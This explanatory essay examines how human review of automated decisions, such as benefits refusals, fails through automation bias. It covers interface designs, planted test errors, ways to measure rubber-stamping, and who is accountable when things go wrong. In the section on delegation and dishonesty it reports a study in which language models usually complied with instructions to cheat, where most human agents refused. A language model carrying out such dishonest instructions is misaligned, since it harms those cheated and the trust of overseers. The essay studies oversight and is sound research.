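The simplest change is to hide the system's suggestion until the caseworker has recorded his own answer. He then has to read the file, and he can't unconsciously search it for reasons to agree with a suggestion he hasn't seen.

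Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in a 2021 experiment with 199 people, along with two other ways of making people think: delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only when they pressed a button. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an office that chooses software by asking staff what they like could easily pick one that does less to prevent this reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

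Judging first also takes longer, and its benefits may fade. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who saw an algorithm's advice on every case learned to imitate it, so even the predictions they made before seeing the advice came to resemble its past advice. After six months, the caseworker's first answer may be his guess at what the system will recommend. The council can slow this down by giving him the results of investigated claims, so that he learns from what was true rather than from what the system predicted.

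### A recommendation, a score or the evidence

American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment give judges several kinds of advice at once. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes two six-level scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and how much misconduct it will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature.

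The scores are predictions, while the recommendation also includes somebody's decision about how much risk is acceptable. A judge who sees only "cash bail" can't tell whether she disagrees with the prediction or the policy. The council's "refuse" has the same problem, because it depends on a cut-off of 80 that someone chose. The caseworker can act on "refuse" quickly but has nothing to check.

Showing only the score leaves the cut-off to caseworkers, but a score can also change their priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing a risk score improved participants' predictions, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. They became more cautious in the loan decisions, which reduced the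 aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the bail decisions, the shift in weighting widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. Government Technology reported that participants didn't seem to realise their thinking had changed.

A council deciding benefits claims is supposed to pay people who qualify and avoid paying people who don't. A score for "probably ineligible" draws the caseworker's attention only to the risk of overpaying. A score for the chance of wrongly refusing someone would contain much the same information, but might well push the caseworker toward paying.

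The system could instead show only evidence, such as the wages on the tax record, the date of the last payment and the letter that contradicts them. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since radiologists did better with the patient's history but no better, on average, with the AI's prediction. Without a score, the caseworker loses information about patterns across thousands of claims, and the system still influences him through what it puts at the top. Showing only evidence still seems worthwhile for eligibility, which legally depends on what this claimant earns and not on what people like her usually earn. It would make less sense for a doctor choosing a drug, because the patient's future response isn't in the file and a good prediction may be the best evidence available.

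### Whether explanations help

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when a system gives its reasons. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly worse when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited, easy-to-read explanation. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

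Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. These results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They will use an explanation to check the answer if it makes checking much quicker, but an explanation that only makes the answer sound reasonable gives busy people a reason to stop checking.

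"Refusal likely, mainly because of income history" is a useless explanation. "This counts £450 a week from an employer whose last payment was on 3 May" is better, because the caseworker can compare the date with the dismissal letter in a few seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, similarly concludes from earlier research that designs work best against automation bias when they get people to verify the output independently. It also warns that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

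Even a good explanation covers only what the system considered. If nobody gave the system the dismissal letter, its explanation will describe the old wages accurately without indicating that anything is missing. The screen therefore also needs to list the information the system was not given.

### How much work it takes to disagree

A designer might let a caseworker accept the system's advice with one click but require a written justification to reject it. Managers may want this because they need to know why people override the system. But it makes accepting the advice less work than rejecting it, so a busy caseworker will be tempted to accept.

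People can resist the temptation to accept a system's wrong advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied an American child-abuse hotline where a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Although staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation, they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. Clerks in Poland's job centres feared their supervisors' reaction and rarely overrode the software. Requiring approval for an override may do less damage than making staff feel that disagreement is unwelcome.

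Designers can also make advice slightly harder to get. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested small hurdles, such as an extra button people had to click to see a language model's answer, shown with a reminder of how good they were at the topic themselves. People consulted the model less, and their accuracy hardly changed. But hurdles on some topics also changed how often people consulted the model on topics without them.

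The system should ask caseworkers for the same work whether they accept or reject its advice, and it should be work they can't do without opening the file, such as entering the claimant's current weekly income and the document that proves it. Making every acceptance laborious would mostly teach them to paste the same sentence into the text box. The council can reasonably require more work before a refusal than before an award, because a wrongful refusal does more harm, but the extra work should be the same whether or not the system suggested refusing.

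None of these design choices will work if staff have bad targets. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets put volume before accuracy. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If the council judges caseworkers by claims closed per day, it rewards them for agreeing with the system.

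### Saying nothing when unsure

A system doesn't have to give advice on every claim. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists got worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain, which is a reason to withhold those predictions. Withholding them doesn't help when the system is confidently wrong, as it may be about a claimant whose old wages look normal.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people first made their own prediction, and an algorithm used it to determine whether to give advice. The algorithm learned to give advice where its assessment was more accurate than the person's, and to withhold misleading advice. People also took more notice of the advice when they didn't get it every time.

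The council would have trouble copying this, because the algorithm has to be trained on cases with known answers, and the council has those only for the claims it has investigated. If the system usually flags disagreements, a caseworker who sees no flag will take that as agreement, and may stop checking the unusual claims that the system couldn't assess. The screen should distinguish "no conflict found" from "unable to assess", and give a reason for the latter, such as "no payroll record since May".

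### Planting known errors

If a system is wrong only once in a hundred claims, its reviewers get out of the habit of expecting errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect using images like those from baggage scanners. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Security screening uses *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The screener learns at once whether she caught the fake. The EDPS suggests the same approach for people who oversee automated decisions. It makes errors common enough to be worth looking for, and it lets the employer measure how many of them people catch. The EDPS also cites research showing that seeing a system's failures firsthand during training can reduce automation bias.

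The council could plant a few fictional claims a week, each with a wrong suggestion attached. It would have to ensure that no planted claim led to a letter or a payment, and it would lose the time staff spent on them. Staff should know that tests exist, because they would feel tricked if they found out later. The council can also only plant errors it has thought of, which is a more serious limitation. For example, nobody running Robodebt would have planted a debt based on averaged income as an error.

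### The whole system, and what the person is for

All these choices affect how well a person reviews advice, yet a law can require a human in the loop without mentioning any of them. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But if the person is slow, biased and too hurried to spot the unusual cases, the resulting system may combine the weaknesses of both.

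Michigan's experience with unemployment fraud supports part of this. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and could start taking their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision, but with 44 per cent of reviewed accusations wrong, that would have been far from enough.

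Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first say what the person is for. They list nine roles, which can overlap:

| Role | What it would mean in the benefits office |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | The caseworker catches wrong wages, unusual circumstances or bias against a group |
| Resilience | He takes over when the system fails, or stops it |
| Justificatory | He gives the woman reasons for the decision |
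| Dignitary | She deals with a person who treats her as one |
| Accountability | Somebody is responsible for the decision |
| Stand-in | His presence shows that the council has done something about the risks |
| Friction | He slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | He keeps his job |
| Interface | He helps her use the system and explains what it says |

A caseworker needs different powers for different roles. If he is there to correct errors, he must be able to change the result. If he is there to give reasons, he must understand the result but needn't be able to change it. If he is there to slow the process down, he only has to take his time. A law that requires only that a human be involved lets the council pick the cheapest role and claim to have complied. Crootof and colleagues also point out that professions sometimes defend their jobs by talking about errors, which makes it easy to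 overlook the option of improving the software.

People may be particularly unreliable at correcting bias. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Those who received fair recommendations, from a system designed to reduce bias, were no more inclined to follow them than those who received unfair ones from a system that wasn't. The professionals also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, so the council can't rely on a caseworker to correct a bias that serves its interests.

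Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the machine, the person and the organisation as one system, as some safety regulators already do. US railway rules require designers of train-control systems to allow for people's limited memory and attention, place displays near the controls that affect them, and give the operator timely feedback on what the automation did and why. Nuclear regulators introduced similar requirements for control rooms after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when instruments showed an open valve as closed.

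Poor design can be deadly. In 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The screen showed the station in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed.

These examples come from fields where mistakes can kill people, and Crootof and colleagues admit that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. Detailed rules on screen layout would probably be excessive for housing benefit. But one railway requirement would be easy to copy. Companies must write down their assumptions about human performance in a form that someone can later compare with what happened. If the council had to record that "caseworkers will notice four out of five wrong refusals", someone could check a year later whether they had.

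### The caseworker's new screen

In the benefits office, the caseworker is there mainly to prevent wrong refusals, and also to give reasons. To serve both aims, the office might handle the woman's claim in the following steps.

1. The system collects her form, tax record, payroll data and letters, and puts them in date order on one screen. The score of 87 doesn't appear. The screen lists anything the system couldn't find or read.
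2. The caseworker enters her current weekly income, selects the document that proves it and records a provisional decision. If he is thinking of refusing, he has to try to phone her first.
3. The system then compares his figure with its own. If they differ, it shows the reason as a fact he can check, such as "the tax record includes wages from a job that ended on 3 May".
4. He keeps his decision or changes it. Both take one click, and the system stores both answers.
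5. Before refusals go out, a second caseworker judges a random sample of them without seeing either answer. If the two caseworkers disagree, a senior colleague decides.

The last step is a version of what the EDPS calls the *four-eyes principle*. It would be quicker for the second person to check the first one's decision instead, but seeing a colleague's decision may influence him as easily as seeing a score. The sample has to include refusals on which the first caseworker and the system agreed, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes they both made.

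This takes more staff time per claim than approving a score. The council would have to find that time, perhaps by letting the system award the simple claims.

The system also has to keep the job of checking its advice bearable. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were small workshops, but they suggest that the council should tell caseworkers where the system tends to fail and show them when errors they reported have been fixed.

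### Measuring whether the review is real

The easiest thing to measure is how often people agree with the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether officers were rubber-stamping them.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) offers a way to separate blind agreement from independent agreement. It models a judge who has some probability *J* of simply following the recommendation, and otherwise decides as she would have without it. If her own judgement would match the recommendation in a share *p* of cases, she agrees with it in a share

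*J* + (1 − *J*)*p*.

When officers agree with 95 per cent of recommendations, *J* is zero if they would have agreed with 95 per cent anyway, and 0.75 if they would have agreed with only 80 per cent. A *J* of 0.75 means the recommendation settled three-quarters of the cases. The paper adds that *J* depends on how an experiment is set up, so the council should measure it under a normal caseload rather than in a quiet pilot.

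The new workflow stores the caseworker's first answer, so the council can see how often he switches to the system's answer when they disagree. The council can then use investigated claims to check who was right. A good reviewer switches often when the system is right and seldom when it is wrong. Because the caseworker may have learned to imitate the system, the council should also have colleagues who haven't used it judge some of the same claims.

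Planted claims give a clearer result. If he rejects 60 per cent of wrong suggestions and 10 per cent of right ones, he is catching errors, though he misses many. If he rejected 60 per cent of both, his rejections would not depend on whether the suggestion was right. With 20 planted errors, the council would know his catch rate only to within about 21 percentage points. With 200 errors across the team, the margin for the team's rate falls to about seven points, so the council should judge the team before it judges individuals.

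The council can also give the same fictional file to many caseworkers, telling half that the system suggests paying the claim and half that it suggests refusing it. The evidence is identical, so any difference in their decisions comes from the suggestion. If 15 per cent of the first group refuse and 55 per cent of the second, the suggestion determines the outcome of about 40 claims in every hundred. To test for selective adherence, the council can also vary the claimant's name and see whether the suggestion affects decisions more for some names than for others.

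Computer logs are easier to collect but provide weaker evidence. A log can show that a caseworker never opened a letter, and so didn't review the claim properly, but opening a letter doesn't prove that he read it. Asking him is probably even less reliable. Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting risk scores in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* and found that people couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

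The council should decide in advance what it will do if the results are bad. The EDPS says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. If the suggestion still determines the outcome of 40% of claims after the redesign, the council should stop telling claimants that a caseworker refused their claims, and give them the notice and right of challenge that apply to automated decisions.

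## Who answers for a bad decision under each arrangement?

If the council tells the woman that a caseworker refused her claim, it gives her someone to blame, whether or not he deserves it. Suppose the refusal was wrong because the score counted her old wages and nobody read her dismissal letter. By the time the council pays her, ten weeks later, she has borrowed money at high interest and her landlord has started to evict her. When she asks who is accountable, she could mean any of four things:

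- The *duty to explain*: someone has to tell her what happened and why.
- *Moral blame*: someone deserves criticism because they did wrong and could have done better.
- *Legal liability*: a court or regulator can order someone to pay, or penalise them.
- The *duty to repair*: someone has to put things right, for her and for anyone else the same mistake affected.

Blame for a bad decision and the duty to compensate for it can fall on different people. A restaurant that serves bad oysters from a normally reliable supplier may owe its customers compensation even though nobody in the kitchen did anything wrong.

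### One wrongful refusal, three times over

If Parliament has changed the rules so that the council may refuse any claim scoring above 80, the refusal may be lawful. The council did what the rule allowed, so the claimant can win an appeal only if Parliament also let the tribunal look at her real income. The council can tell her the score and the cut-off, but it may need the supplier to explain why she scored 87. Any blame belongs mostly to the ministers who gave the score legal force and the officials who vouched for it, if they should have known that it handled recent job losses badly.

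If the designers were supposed to fit the system to the existing rules, refusing a claim by counting wages the claimant no longer earns breaks those rules, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal. The council can't defend itself by pointing to the software. It may be able to recover money from its supplier, but the claimant doesn't have to wait for that. Who is to blame depends on who knew what. An analyst may have misread the income rule, or a manager may have launched the system after it failed a test.

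If a caseworker decided, he should be able to explain why he preferred the tax record to the claimant's letter. He deserves blame if he had the letter and the time to read it. If he had under four minutes per claim, his managers deserve more of the blame. The council still refused her claim, so she appeals against its decision rather than suing him.

| | Rules changed to fit the system | System changed to fit the rules | Caseworker decides |
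| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain | Council, with the supplier's help | Council, from the system's records | Caseworker |
| Blame | Ministers, and officials who vouched for the score | Whoever wrote, tested or approved the faulty reading | Caseworker if he could have caught it, otherwise his managers |
| Liability | Possibly nobody | Council, which may claim against its supplier | Council |
| Repair | Council, if the new law requires it | Council, for everyone the fault affected | Council, though it may correct only her claim |

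So the arrangement changes who gets the blame more than who pays. The exception is the first column, where a rule change can remove the legal wrong altogether.

Even where the council is liable, British law gives her less than she might expect. In the 1980s the Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that a man wrongly refused unemployment benefit couldn't sue for the official's carelessness, partly because he had a right of appeal. A tribunal can get the woman her ten weeks' benefit, but it won't pay the interest on her loan or give her back the flat. An ombudsman may recommend some compensation for delay or poor administration. Ji proposes a wider duty, called *counterfactual reparation*, to acknowledge and repair the alternatives that an AI-influenced decision closed off. For her, reparation would start with the tenancy. It would be expensive and hard to measure, but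 backdated benefit alone leaves her with most of the losses from the council's mistake.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. If it behaves as described, its operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, its manufacturer does. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes in response to its surroundings, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

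One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

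Matthias's argument works best for systems that learn while in use. A council's supplier would more likely train the scoring model once, test it and leave it unchanged until the next update. People also take responsibility for risks without being able to predict each accident. A council that knows its system wrongly refuses 40 in every 1,000 eligible people has chosen to accept about that many wrongful refusals, even though it can't say who will be affected. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, but nobody needs a guarantee to be responsible for taking a known risk. He also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings.

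Matthias also mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. The responsibility gap looks smaller when they are separated, because someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. He himself points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The woman could likewise be compensated for her rent arrears without anyone being found at fault.

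One way to close the responsibility gap is to have a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, arguing that the software exists for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. That goes too far, since a caseworker can use software to gather records and still judge the claim. But Matthias is right that cost is a problem. Councils buy these systems largely to save staff time, and the easiest way to save more is to have staff keep signing off on results but spend less time checking them.

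### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had only been monitoring. Much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' errors.

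A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for periods when its own system was driving. Federal investigators identified the driver's inattention as the main cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

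Vasquez did something wrong, so she isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone. Most real cases will be like this, because someone looking for an operator's mistake can usually find one. It helps to ask what other competent people would have done in the same position. The council could answer that with the planted claims it uses to measure its reviewers. If the team misses 40 per cent of planted errors at the normal pace, a caseworker who missed the woman's letter performed much like his colleagues, and disciplining him won't protect the next claimant.

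Matthias's responsibility gap and Elish's moral crumple zone can both occur in the same office. When nobody can explain why the system gave a score of 87, the inquiry blames the person who signed off on the decision.

### Human oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies blame their staff when something goes wrong. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case.

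*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named after a marketing tactic. Companies can mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safer, just as they use "greenwashing" to look kinder to the environment than they are. "Human in the loop" comes partly from robotics, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path. The council sends the woman its refusal, but nothing tells the caseworker that he got it wrong. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

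Lawmakers can give companies an incentive to engage in humanwashing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. But it did not cover harm caused by a person who made a decision after considering an AI's advice. Wilson and colleagues see this as an incentive to say that a human was involved without saying what that person did. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, but the word "solely" in the GDPR still creates a similar incentive.

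*Humanwashing* is a short position paper and doesn't count how often this happens. It also repeats Green's claim that there is no empirical evidence that human oversight helps, which is too strong. Staff at the American child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. A better criticism is that oversight sometimes works, but an agency shouldn't get credit for it until someone has checked that it works there.

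### Whether it helps to name the decider

Defenders of human deciders can reply that a named person with real authority gives the woman someone to hold to account. Her refusal letter might come from a Mr Harris, who gives his phone number and can reopen the claim, instead of from "the Housing Benefit Team". She could then ask him why he ignored her dismissal, and he might award the benefit that afternoon. He also knows when he decides that he may have to justify himself to her, and people who expect to answer for a decision are less prone to automation bias.

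This is a real advantage, mainly for explaining decisions and correcting mistakes quickly, but it depends on how many of the claims Mr Harris has judged himself. If he looks properly into one in ten and signs the rest, nine callers in ten will hear him read out what is on his screen. Callers can't tell in advance which kind of answer they will get, because his name is on every letter.

Mr Harris can't answer for the caseload, the cut-off of 80 or the decision to buy the system either. The council needs to name a second person for those, someone senior enough to suspend the system. Since 2016, British banks have similarly had to assign their main areas of responsibility to named senior managers, whom regulators can penalise if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many were locked out of their accounts. In 2023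 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure the supplier was ready. A housing director with the same duty would have a personal reason to ask how many wrongful refusals the caseworkers catch.

So Green's criticism applies when the person named as responsible has no authority. The reply succeeds only when the person named controlled what went wrong, and meeting that condition usually requires naming two people.

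### Getting dishonest results without asking for them

Senior managers also need to answer for their instructions, because software makes it easier to get a dishonest result without asking for one. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could cheat by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

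About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. When people had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report for each number, about three-quarters were honest. But when they only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could profit from a lie without spelling it out, and more than four-fifths cheated to some degree.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from humans. But most human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the language models usually complied. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warnings explicitly prohibited cheating in that particular task.

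Reporting a die roll for a few pence is very different from deciding a benefits claim, and the participants mostly knew the honest answer. Still, a manager who would never write "refuse people who are entitled" might set a system to "minimise overpayments" and not ask how it does so. A caseworker given the same target might object. An inquiry into a wrongful refusal should therefore examine the goals that managers set, and the council should record those goals along with what the system must not do to reach them.

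### Moving responsibility to the company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the crumple-zone problem. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must become its *authorised self-driving entity* and take responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

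Suppose a car drives itself through a red light while the person behind the wheel, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*, is reading. Prosecutors can't charge her with a driving offence for that, but regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. She is still responsible for things she can control, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for the handover ends.

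The Act and an earlier one from 2018 also separate the other kinds of accountability. Inspectors can investigate an accident to find out what happened, but not to decide who was to blame. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays anyone injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove a fault in the software. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which could be the manufacturer. Regulators can order a company to put right the harm it caused. Companies and their managers can face criminal charges for withholding safety information or giving false information about safety.

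The handover is the scheme's weak point. A person who has been reading for an hour may be in no state to drive, so the Act requires the car to give her enough time to take over and to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. If regulators approved too short a time, she could again be blamed for a crash she couldn't prevent. The scheme also relies on a definite moment when control passes from the car to the driver, and there is no such moment when a caseworker reads a claim with a score of 87 in front of him. But paying first and arguing about fault afterwards would work just as well for benefits. The council could pay the claimant's losses and then settle with its supplier.

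### The chatbot that gave the wrong advice

Where no special law applies, companies have tried to shift responsibility away from themselves. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and later asked for a partial refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

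The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot, in effect, as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website, just as any page is.

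The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal made it without any information from the airline about how the chatbot worked. It also doesn't make companies liable for every false answer. Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. But the airline couldn't escape liability by blaming the chatbot. If the woman had any right to sue the council for carelessness, the same reasoning would prevent it from escaping liability by blaming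 its score.

### The vendor that says it only advises

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring software company says that its customers make the decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers.

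American discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a software supplier can be such an agent if employers give it a job they would traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Mobley, the plaintiff, alleged that tools supplied by Workday recommended some candidates and rejected others, and didn't merely apply the employers' criteria. Lin found this enough to count as taking part in the decision, and saw no reason to treat a function differently because software carries it out.

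At the hearing, Lin had described a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Lin thought the law's wording on agents was meant to close this gap. A similar gap in protection lay behind the SCHUFA ruling.

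Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that the case could continue. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The remaining claims concern *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a group even if nobody intended it. In May 2025 she let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants can't, according to HR Dive, so that question may well decide a later appeal.

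In September the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that a court would have to examine each job separately to see whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

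Workday says that applicants described the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. But most job applications fail at any employer, so this similarity doesn't show whether the software rejected older people more often than younger ones. That would require comparing rejection rates by age, and Workday says that the data exchanged in the case include no ages. The missing data mainly hurt the applicants, because they have to prove their case.

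Workday also says that its tools have "human oversight at their core" and that customers keep full control of hiring. That may be true, but the test in *Humanwashing* requires evidence of how often recruiters look at candidates the software ranks low, and a court is a good place to ask for it.

Much depends on whether the applicants can sue together. Workday wants Lin to dismiss the 15,000 people's claims but leave them free to sue separately, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The applicants argued in September that the case is too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). If they are right and Lin dismisses the claims, the 2024 ruling could stand and still help hardly anyone.

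*Mobley* wouldn't directly help the woman, since it concerns employment. New EU rules on defective products wouldn't help someone like her either. They cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and don't require a victim to prove carelessness, but they deal with death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not money lost because of a wrongful refusal.

### Why fear of blame favours the machine

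Liability can also change the decision. If a caseworker or doctor expects to be blamed more for overriding a system than for following it, they have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

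| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI had found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain bleed | 50 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Lung cancer | 64 per cent | 79 per cent |

The radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan in every version. An AI that agreed with him gave him no clear protection compared with having no AI, so the software's main effect was to make disagreeing with it riskier. Telling some participants how often the AI was wrong, for example that half of its flags were false alarms, made them more lenient toward the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case.

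The participants read a short description and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. The experiment also included only radiologists who were wrong. That is realistic, because a radiologist who correctly ignores a false alarm doesn't get sued, but courts therefore see an unrepresentative sample of overrides.

An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) found a similar pattern for treatment. About 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose didn't protect him in the same way. On these results, doctors have a stronger legal reason to accept conventional advice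 than to reject unconventional advice.

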